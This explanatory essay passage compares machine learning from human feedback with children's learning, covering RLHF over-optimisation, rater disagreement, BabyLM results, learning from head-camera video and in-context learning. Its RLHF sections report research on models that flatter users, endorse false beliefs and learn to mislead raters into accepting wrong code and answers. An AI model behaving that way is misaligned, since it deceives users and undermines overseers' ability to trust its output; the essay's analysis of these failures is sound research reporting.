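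Their explanation is that RLHF resembles picking the best of many random candidates. Once someone has looked at a thousand, the next thousand will rarely include one that is much better. The logarithm in Henrich's model of population size arises in a similar way, because the gain there also comes from finding the best of N people.

The slow growth held for reward models of three sizes, and also when the researchers added enough noise to make a third of the labels wrong. With the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Both this study and the 2022 one took the "true" preferences from a model with fixed scores, which does not reproduce how real raters get tired, misread answers and disagree with each other.

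Developers have tried several remedies:

- A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, so it avoided the fall but didn't raise the peak. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that reducing β improved two small language models up to a point, which means that too much caution has a cost as well.
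- Several reward models can score each answer, so that an error in one has less influence. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 and concluded that it reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.
- A penalty for long answers removes one obvious way to raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The same study found that models trained without a separate reward model over-optimise in much the same way.

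### Flattery

Over-optimisation would be a problem even if raters made no mistakes. But raters also have preferences that a good teacher would not want to pass on, such as a liking for agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people are more likely to choose an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for whether the answer is true. A model trained on such choices can learn to tell users they are right when they have made a mistake, which researchers call sycophancy.

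*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference among raters turns into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before RLHF. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. By the formula above, the model will agree with the user 29% of the time after RLHF at β = 1 and 75% of the time at β = 0.2. If the model never agreed with the error before RLHF, the formula predicts that it would not agree afterward either.

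Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of n answers, flattery increased with n on those questions and decreased on the others.

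This second result gives reason to doubt that comparisons must lead to flattery. On most questions, the reward models had learned to favour the truth, and training on them would make a model more honest. Whether RLHF produces flattery depends on what the raters prefer and how well the reward model captures it. However, the researchers generated the answers by instructing a model to agree or disagree, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for answers that a model gives without such instructions.

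Users may be worse judges than hired raters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The study also found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than other people did, including when these involved manipulation or deception.

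In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

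OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and started to restore the old version on Monday. It's unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode shows that users' approval, both in the training data and in the tests, can fail to reveal a problem that a few experienced people notice.

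The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when its metrics are good. Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the raters' bias. They have proved that their version changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. Other researchers had earlier reduced flattery with a penalty of this kind. It is hard to build a program that reliably detects agreement, because an answer may agree with a false belief only by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

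They also suspect that flattery gets worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because any misconception in the question is likely to be her own. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would help, but it would rule out data from thumbs-up buttons, which are pressed by the people who asked.

### Work that raters cannot judge

A rater who reads a 300-line program in ten minutes may miss an error. If she approves programs that look right, training will favour them whether or not they work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a test of this on programming and on questions about a text. The researchers trained one model on an ordinary, imperfect reward and another on whether its answers were correct.

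The model trained on correctness gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. With the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and so did the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The researchers conclude that the model trained on the imperfect reward learned to exploit weaknesses in the raters' judgement.

On the questions about a text, the model trained on correctness wasn't rewarded for explaining its answers well, and many raters said they were unsure about them. So a correct answer doesn't necessarily convince people, and a model may need separate training to make its work easy to check. Developers can train directly on correctness when a program can test the answer, as with much mathematics and code, but no program can test advice on whether to leave a job.

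### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the data looks the same as if every rater preferred short answers 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores short answers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than long ones. A policy that starts out giving each kind half the time will then give short answers 60% of the time at β = 1, but 88% of the time at β = 0.2. Training can therefore amplify a modest majority preference so much that people who prefer long answers rarely get one.

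This is a nuisance when it affects the length of answers. Whose preferences the model learns matters more when people disagree about abortion or how to raise children. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT mainly reflects the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general. They found that people who had contributed nothing to the training data liked its answers about as much as the original contractors did, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 people. But Ouyang and colleagues say it remains unclear how well such models do with broader groups, or on questions where people disagree about what the model should do.

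### Principles, comments and conversations

Developers can also write down what they want from a model, rather than only giving it choices between two answers. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a model also makes some of the comparisons between answers. A principle covers cases that no rater has seen, and people can read it, argue about it and change it.

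A written principle affects a model's behaviour only if training gives it enough weight. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about its failed update to the model, explains that the company starts from written principles called the Model Spec, then uses signals such as thumbs-up clicks to teach models how to apply them. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but in this update the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback, and the model flattered people anyway.

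People can also explain what is wrong with a particular answer. Unlike a thumbs-down, a comment such as "the dose is right for an adult, but she asked about a toddler" identifies the error and implies a correction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to use such comments. The model writes several revisions of its answer in response to the comment, a scoring function picks the revision that follows the comment best, and developers train the model on the chosen revisions.

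This works only if the model understands the comment. When tested on removing offensive words from a sentence as instructed, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. The models of 2022 were weak by current standards, but the result suggests why developers started with comparisons. A reward model can learn from a click even if the language model doesn't understand English well enough to use a written comment.

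*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes leaving out the score and training the model on answers paired with the comments they received. The model then learns which kinds of answers get which kinds of comments. The researchers compare this to image generators, which learn from captioned pictures and can then combine captions in ways they have never seen. Similarly, a model that has seen some answers described as correct but long-winded and others as short but wrong might produce one that is short and correct.

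The largest potential source of comments is the conversations that people already have with chatbots. Users rephrase a question when the answer missed the point, complain, or say thank you and move on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a method that learns from such remarks and from a user's earlier conversations. The method clearly outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results separately for each user. This could ease the problem of disagreement, because a model that adapts to each user doesn't have to give everybody the majority's answer. However, the researchers trained on a fixed collection of conversations. They expect, but have not shown, that a model that kept learning from its users would improve more.

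Ordinary conversation is hard to turn into a score. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' reactions, which are graded on a scale where a 5 requires explicit satisfaction. "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" earns a 4. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, since the user may be pleased or may have given up. In unclear cases like this, the instructions let the grader base the score on the quality of the answer instead, so the reward model partly learns the grader's opinion rather than the user's. Praise is also a doubtful signal, for the same reason as a thumbs-up.

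It is too early to say how much better these methods are than comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that published results in this field are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings.

### Why it differs from teaching

Machines can learn things from people's judgements that nobody could demonstrate, such as the backflip. But standard RLHF uses very little of what a human teacher provides. The islander who handed over a red berry told the visitor something by choosing it over a blue one. In RLHF, a program chooses the two answers, and the rater can only say which is better. She can't show the model a more useful example or skip what it has already learned. Even if she could, the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't use the information in her choice of example, because it treats her answer as a noisy measurement of a score.

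This supports the interaction form of the claim as a description of the method that made chatbots useful, but it gives little support to the word "never". Developers chose comparisons because they are cheap to collect, consistent, and work even with a model that can't follow an explanation. Today's language models can follow many explanations, and the experiments with comments and conversations are attempts to train models on explanations.

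## Do machines need more examples than people do?

A child who hears 2,000 words an hour and is awake for 15 hours a day hears about 11 million words a year, or 110 million by her tenth birthday. The hourly rate comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* suggests that children reach about 100 million words closer to age 13. Families differ a lot in how much they talk, so 100 million words by age ten is only a rough estimate.

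Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, reported that it pretrained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. If the same rate held for all the text, Qwen3's training data came to about 27 trillion words, and

27 trillion ÷ 100 million = 270,000.

A person who hears 11 million words a year would need about 2.5 million years to hear roughly 27.5 trillion words. In the 92,000 years quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the same person would hear only about a trillion.

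The ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because Qwen3's training text covered more than a hundred languages and a lot of computer code and mathematics, and the models can do many things that no ten-year-old can. To find out how efficiently a machine learns language, researchers have to train it on about as many words as a child hears and test what it can do.

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, says toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The quote appears in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), an August 2026 press report that summarises MIT Technology Review's interviews with experts and describes no new experiment.

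### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual competition called BabyLM, in which teams train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply transcripts of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams may use other text.

One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words and about 81% after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time, and their majority vote agrees with it about 96% of the time. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding,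 the best entries in 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words.

So Frank's remark is too pessimistic about grammar. Wilcox (2025), the organisers' account of the first competition, concludes that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way people plausibly do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical. They compared such models from several years and found that the models generally score below people on grammar. They also cite an objection to the test: people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a second version of it.

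The training also differs from a childhood in that a model can go over the same text repeatedly, which the word limit does not count. Teams in the first two competitions could run the same text through a model as often as they liked. More passes raised the scores, so in 2025 the organisers set a maximum of ten. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words, or about 90 years of listening. The organisers had argued that people remember what they hear and can learn from it again, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

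The winning models also don't learn mainly from the kind of speech children hear. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none. Bazin and colleagues found that more child-like text helped only some of the time. This is surprising if parents' speech is especially good teaching material. Perhaps it is useful to a child because of when and where the parent says it, which a transcript mostly leaves out.

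Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most effective entries changed the design of the network or the task it trained on. GPT-BERT, for example, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Later entries improved on it by hiding easy words less often, so the model practised more on hard ones. The most popular approach, presenting simple text before difficult text, did not consistently help. Ordering the text by its effect on the model worked better.

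### Adding a teacher

The 2025 competition also tested whether a model learns better with a teacher. Teams could use a second language model, already trained on far more text, to comment on the student model's writing or to write new material in response to it. The student could receive at most 100 million words from all sources and write at most 100 million of its own.

In the organisers' own version, the student continued a passage from its opening, and the teacher corrected the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student trained on the corrected text, then on comparisons that ranked the teacher's version above its own. The process ran for 20 rounds.

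Some teams did better than this, and one of the competition's winners used reinforcement learning with a teacher. But scores were generally higher in the 100-million-word category without a teacher. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough.

This is evidence against the idea that any responsive teacher would close the gap, but it is weak because different teams used different methods and nobody compared the same student with and without help across the whole competition. The teachers were also unlike parents, who can see what a toddler is looking at and seldom correct the toddler's grammar. The students in the competition weren't looking at anything. In 2026 the organisers dropped the separate category for teachers and allowed such methods in the main ones. They also added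 a category for English, Dutch and Chinese, which *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes as their first move beyond English.

### Learning from a baby's point of view

Children hear words while they look at things, and several teams have tried to give machines the same experience. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used video from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore between the ages of six and 25 months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, the 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life and contained about 250,000 words.

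Their network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of language, so the study shows that a machine can learn some words from a small part of one child's experience. But the main test used common objects in frames from Sam's own recordings, and recognising those is much easier than recognising a cup in a stranger's kitchen.

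A larger experiment, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse results. Some of the recent press coverage is based on it, including a Wired article that DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* summarises in Turkish. The team, which came from Meta and several universities and included Frank, trained models on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, and trained the same kinds of models on three other collections of similar size.

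They measured how well the words in each collection matched the pictures by using an existing model to compare the real pairs with randomly shuffled ones. A score of 0 means the real pairs matched no better than the shuffled ones, and the maximum is 1. They then tested the trained models on nouns, adjectives and grammar with two-choice questions. One type of model learned by matching pictures with words, as Vong's had, and the other by writing captions.

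| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' first-person video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models learned almost nothing about word meanings from the children's video. Existing models trained on huge web datasets scored between 79% and 93% on the same kind of test.

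Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between words and pictures. A father may say "we're going to Grandma's later" while his daughter stares at a spoon. To test this, they gave some photographs the wrong captions, and scores fell as the share of wrong captions rose. But with 75% of the captions shuffled, the matching model still scored 61.2%, well above its score from the children's video. Either much less than a quarter of what people say around a child describes what she is looking at, or the video is hard to learn from for other reasons as well, such as blurred images or a narrower range of objects.

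Children learn from this material anyway. The models had the same kind of experience as a child but learned much less from it, so the experiment shows an efficiency gap that the size of the internet doesn't explain. DonanımHaber reports that Frank's team has since used the same recordings to try a new type of model that is better at learning how objects move and what causes what.

### What should count as training

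Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that comparisons of word counts leave out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, she has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the roughly two million fibres in her optic nerves carries one byte per second, her eyes have delivered

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million = 115 trillion bytes.

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 144 trillion bytes. Measured this way, the gap of 270,000 almost disappears.

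However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives about 120 million bytes and learns hardly anything from them. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so learning language can't require large amounts of visual data. Adding pictures has not yet made language models more efficient. In Lin's experiment, training on the children's video together with the words slightly lowered the models' scores on tests of language alone. *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also contains evidence that models trained on images and text tend to do worse on such tests. This may be because current methods don't yet use visual data well.

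A second argument is that evolution should count as a human's pretraining, because a newborn brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Josh Tenenbaum makes a related point in MIT's report, saying that humans "start out intelligent at simple things". The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the speech they hear is consistent with endlessly many grammars.

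But evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model's knowledge in our genes. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it would fit into 750 megabytes. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Genes also can't contain the words of Mandarin or English, since any healthy baby can learn either. Genes can, however, contain instructions for building a good learner, and even short instructions can build something very complicated.

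That makes evolution more like the work of the engineers who design neural networks than like pretraining. If we add our ancestors' experience to the child's total, we should add every failed experiment in AI research to the machine's. It is simpler to leave both out and compare how much experience each learner needs once it exists. The child still needs less, but this doesn't tell us whether the reason is better teachers or a better brain.

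Whether to count pretraining when a machine learns a new task from a few examples depends on the purpose. A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints cares only about the extra examples it has to supply, but a comparison with children has to include the pretraining, because the ability to learn from a few examples depends on it. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's small collections could not reliably learn a task from examples in their input. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network needed for this formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and even 2.5 billion is about 170 years of listening.

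Pretraining doesn't remove the need for further examples either. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have, even polishing Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. The podcast argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and may not have become much more efficient at learning from it. The BabyLM winners' results suggest that better methods help, at least on a small scale.

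### How much of the gap is social

The best evidence that a live person makes learning more efficient comes from children, such as the American babies who learned Mandarin sounds from a visitor but not from recordings. In the berry example, one berry chosen by a helpful islander told the visitor more than two random ones. The difference can be far greater when there are more possibilities. Suppose a learner wants to find the highest safe setting on a dial with 1,000 marks. A teacher can show her with two examples that 430 is safe and 431 isn't. With random examples, she would need about 1,500 on average to see both. In principle, good teaching could account for a large part of the gap.

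Some children learn to talk with little direct teaching. Marisa Casillas and colleagues reported in 2020 that young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico heard speech addressed to them for less than four minutes an hour, yet their early speech developed on about the usual schedule. These children spent their days among people, so they could still learn from others by watching and overhearing. But the finding suggests that constant attention from a responsive adult isn't what makes children learn so efficiently.

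Active exploration can also greatly improve learning without a teacher. Herald Business describes a 2026 study by Theodore Tinker and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, who trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "look at the magenta pillar". Robots that earned points only for completing commands succeeded 41% of the time. Robots that also earned points for surprising results and unusual movements reached 85.1% after the same amount of training. However, that training took 60,000 trials in a world with only six actions, six colours and five objects. These combine into 180 commands, so the robots had over 300 trials per command.

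Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued in March 2026 that the main problem is how engineers divide up machines' learning. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they think people constantly combine learning by observation with learning by action, while engineers build separate systems for each. A toddler watches someone stack blocks, tries it, and watches more carefully when the tower falls. Watching the other person is social, but when she looks and what she tries next depend on her own brain and body.

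Most of the evidence involves several of children's advantages at once. Caroline Rowland's framework, as Lancaster University describes it, doesn't separate the contributions of children's senses, exploration and social skills. Lin and colleagues likewise report that their models lacked gaze and pointing, as well as action, a longer memory for what people had been talking about and better ways to handle mismatched words and pictures.

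More head-camera video won't easily separate these causes. When a baby reaches for a cup and her mother says "cup", the word comes at the right moment because the mother is responding to the baby. A model trained on the recording gets the same word and picture, but it didn't choose the cup and nobody responded to it. To measure how much the response helps learning, researchers would have to compare a machine that interacts with a person to an identical machine trained on a recording of the session, much as Kuhl did with babies.

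## Can a machine learn on the spot from the person in front of it?

That experiment would need a machine that can notice what a person is doing, learn the skill from her during the session and still have it a week later. Language models can often pick up a task within minutes. But the models that researchers have tested are worse than people at reading faces and bodies, and what a model learns in a session is usually lost unless a program saves it.

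### Reading faces and bodies

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used 250 three-second clips of social scenes. At least ten people rated each clip on questions such as how much the people in it were facing each other, communicating or acting jointly. The team then tried to predict the average ratings with more than 350 neural networks.

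The researchers ran each clip, or a caption of it, through a model and recorded the model's internal activity. The models didn't answer any questions, though press reports describe them as being asked to judge the clips. The researchers used 200 clips to fit a formula that predicted the human ratings from the recorded activity, then tested it on the other 50. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the human ratings, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

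CLIP, an OpenAI network from 2021, was the best image model overall. It scored 0.78 on whether people were facing each other, 0.49 on whether they were communicating and 0.32 on whether they were acting jointly. The last score means that its predictions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The human raters agreed with each other well, though the paper shows their agreement only as lines on a chart.

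Language models predicted the social ratings better, with the best models overall scoring up to 0.71 on acting jointly. But their task was easier, because they used captions by people who had been told to describe the actions and interactions, and who had therefore already worked out what was going on. Shuffling the words of the captions made no significant difference for most of the ratings, so the predictions seem to have depended mainly on which words appeared.

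Leyla Isik, who led the study, thinks the models lack "something fundamental about the way humans are processing scenes", according to SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025). The study can't support such a broad conclusion. Its models included GPT-2, from 2019, and Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* notes that the study left out the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of what the models lacked may also be fairly simple. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that much of it is the position of people's bodies in three dimensions.

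In a study presented at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference, researchers at Cornell University tested six models that can answer questions about a video, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from DeepSeek. They showed the models short scenes in which something might go wrong, such as a toddler carrying an overfull cup of coffee, and asked whether each scene would end well or badly. According to Infobae's *Del contexto a los gestos* (2026), the best open model was right 70% of the time and the best commercial one about 63%, close to the average person.

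The models then had to guess the outcome from the faces of people watching the scenes. Their accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, about the same as tossing a coin, and some models gave the same answer for every video. Rambler's *Исследование показало слабое место современных моделей ИИ* says people do much better at this but gives no figure.

Machines can be trained to use people's facial expressions. Infobae reports that researchers had earlier trained models to predict the outcomes of these same scenes from viewers' expressions. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed bystanders' faces from below the chin with a neck-mounted camera, and trained a model to detect a robot's mistakes from their reactions. The model did better than standard methods, especially with people whose reactions were already in its training data. The commercial models' failure on faces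 is therefore more likely due to their training than to a limit on what neural networks can learn.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old when the Cornell results came out. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) tested newer models on video from a robot that stands still and holds a tray. The models had to say whether a particular person was about to take something from the tray or put something on it. Each of the 100 clips ended about a second before this happened or, for the 75 people who never touched the tray, before they came closest.

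The table converts some published rates into approximate numbers of people. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the share of real interactions found with the share of "yes" answers that were right.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Interactions found (of 25) | False alarms (of 75) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | Video | 21–22 | 9 | 0.77 |
| People, on average | Moving stick figure | 14 | 10 | 0.57 |
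| Qwen3.5-35B | One cropped image | 14 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.6-Flash | Video and cropped image | 18 | 25 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Video | 21 | 42 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Video | 18 | 33 | 0.47 |
| Someone who always answers "yes" | Nothing | 25 | 75 | 0.40 |

The best model did only as well as people who saw a stick figure on a still background. Video helped people a lot, because it showed where someone was looking and whether their hands were full, but it made Qwen3.5-35B worse. In their written reasoning, the models often considered only whether the person was approaching. Qwen3.8-Max did no better than Qwen3.5-35B, despite having nearly 70 times as many weights.

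Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one robot, six human judges and three families of models that had no training for the task. The two models tested at different frame rates also did better with more frames per second, so the set-up may have limited their performance. There has been some progress, too. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash described people's emotions as a robot handed them objects. Their descriptions were much closer to those of human observers than the descriptions from older face-reading software were.

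### Learning from the current input

A machine that misses a frown can still learn from what the person says or types. Suppose a shop manager gives a language model four customer complaints marked "today" or "this week", and then a fifth without a mark. The model will often apply her rule to the fifth, even if she has never stated it and no other shop uses it. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its current input without changing its weights. It became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

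The weights can stay the same because a language model works out each new word from everything in the input so far. Different examples produce different activity in the network, and so different answers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one simple mechanism, in which some parts of a network find earlier places where the current word appeared and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, the model is more likely to predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

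Pretraining produces this ability because human writing is full of patterns that start partway through a document, such as the layout of a table or the rules of an invented game. A network makes better predictions if it picks up these patterns quickly, so the slow training of its weights also gives it a much faster way to learn from the text it is reading.

### Following a partner through a new course

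In 2023, Avishkar Bhoopchand, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar kind of fast learning from another player's movements. Their agent, a program controlling a simulated body, moved through a hilly landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earned points by visiting the spheres in the right order, which it was not given, and lost points for mistakes. Five spheres allow 24 possible circuits, so guessing would probably lose points.

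A partner who knew the order of the spheres could show the agent the way. The partner was a program during training, but a human controlled it in some of the tests. The agent followed the human through a landscape it had never seen, and when the partner disappeared partway through, it kept following the same circuit from memory. Its weights didn't change during the test. The agent had never trained on recordings of humans, and its reward depended only on the spheres, so it learned to imitate because imitation earned points.

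The researchers removed parts of the training one at a time to find out which ones mattered:

- The agent needed a memory, so that earlier moments could affect later choices.
- It needed a knowledgeable partner during training, since it would otherwise have had nobody to learn to follow.
- The partner had to vanish at unpredictable times. An agent whose partner never leaves can just follow and has no reason to remember the route.
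- An extra training task, predicting where the partner was, made the agent pay attention to it.
- The landscapes had to vary, and get harder as the agent improved, so that it couldn't rely on knowing one course.

The list overlaps with what developmental psychologists say about children, who also have to pay attention to the person who knows and remember the lesson after she has gone. But the agent's task was much easier than a child's, because its partner had the same kind of body and the agent only had to learn a route. The agent also needed very long training before it could learn quickly, much like the robots that can copy a task from a single video.

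### A map without mind-reading

Nothing on that list is a theory of the partner's thoughts, although a large network might develop something like one unnoticed. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* by using agents simple enough to specify completely.

The agents looked for rewards on a board of 100 squares with walls. Four squares were worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points, and an agent lost one point for each step that earned nothing. A round ended when the agent reached a positive reward or after 40 steps. An expert that had practised for 120 rounds shared the board with the learner for ten rounds. The expert then left, and the learner played another ten rounds alone.

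Each agent kept an estimate of how good each move was on each square. Some also kept a map, meaning a record of where each move had taken them, and used it to rehearse moves between steps. The learners used one of two social cues. With the first, a learner added a bonus κ to its estimate for any move it saw the expert make:

new estimate = old estimate + κ.

With the second, it mixed its own choice with a step towards the expert, where ω sets how much the expert counts:

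chance of a move = (1 − ω) × own preference + ω × (1 if the move leads closest to the expert, otherwise 0).

Neither rule has a term for what the expert wants or believes.

Learners that used the first cue did as well as the expert while it was there and kept their level after it left. Learners that used the second cue without a map did worse once the expert was gone than an agent that had always been alone, because they knew only the squares along the expert's path and hadn't learned to choose for themselves. Those that used the second cue with a map kept improving and eventually overtook the learners that had used the first.

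Keßler and colleagues also found that learners accompanied by the expert ended up with maps more like the expert's than lone agents did, especially near the rewards, although the expert never communicated its map. The learners followed the expert to the useful parts of the board and learned the layout there through individual learning. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, agents with maps soon adjusted. When they moved the starting squares, agents that had a map and had earlier been accompanied by the expert still did better than agents with only a map.

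These results weaken the claim that learning from others depends on working out what they intend to do. A child, animal or machine can get a usable picture of its world by following someone else around. This also fits the simpler explanations of the infant lamp experiments, which attribute the infants' behavior mostly to attention or posture.

But the simulation left out the situations in which mind-reading is most useful. The expert wanted the same rewards as the learner, had the same body and never had its hands full, so copying it was nearly always a good idea. It also didn't choose its moves to teach anyone, whereas the red berry from the helpful islander was informative only because he had chosen it. The study included no agents that infer goals, so it doesn't show how much they would have gained, and Keßler and colleagues haven't yet tested their account on people. They also never changed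 the walls, which would have been a harder test of the learners' maps.

### Why the lesson usually doesn't last

If a shop manager starts a new conversation the next morning, the model will no longer have her rule. The rule affected only the activity that the network computed from her examples, and the new input doesn't contain them. To keep the rule inside the network, somebody would have to change the weights.

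Developers usually don't change a model's weights after releasing it. Millions of people may use the same weights, so a change made for one shop would affect everyone else. The change could also reveal private information, and it would make earlier safety tests less informative because they were done on a slightly different network. Users may also teach a model bad things on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after people got it to post racist messages.

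Giving each user a separate copy would avoid some of these problems, but a million copies of the largest Qwen3 model, at 470 gigabytes each, would take up 470 million gigabytes. A small add-on for each user would need much less space. In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft adapted GPT-3 by training an extra set of weights that took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

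A more basic difficulty is that new learning can damage old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights affect many answers. For example, suppose a tiny network has three weights, a = 6, b = 4 and c = 2. It answers one question with a + b, which correctly gives 10, and another with a + c, which gives 8 when the right answer is 4. Training on the second question lowers a and c equally, to 4 and 0. The second answer is now right, but the first has dropped to 8, and it stays wrong because the training doesn't include the first question.

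Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. They taught a small network sums with the number one, then sums with the number two, and it quickly stopped getting the first set right. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the tiny network, this would produce weights that give both answers, such as a = 6, b = 4 and c = −2. But it requires storing old data and training on it again each time, which is slow when the goal is to learn one shop's rule.

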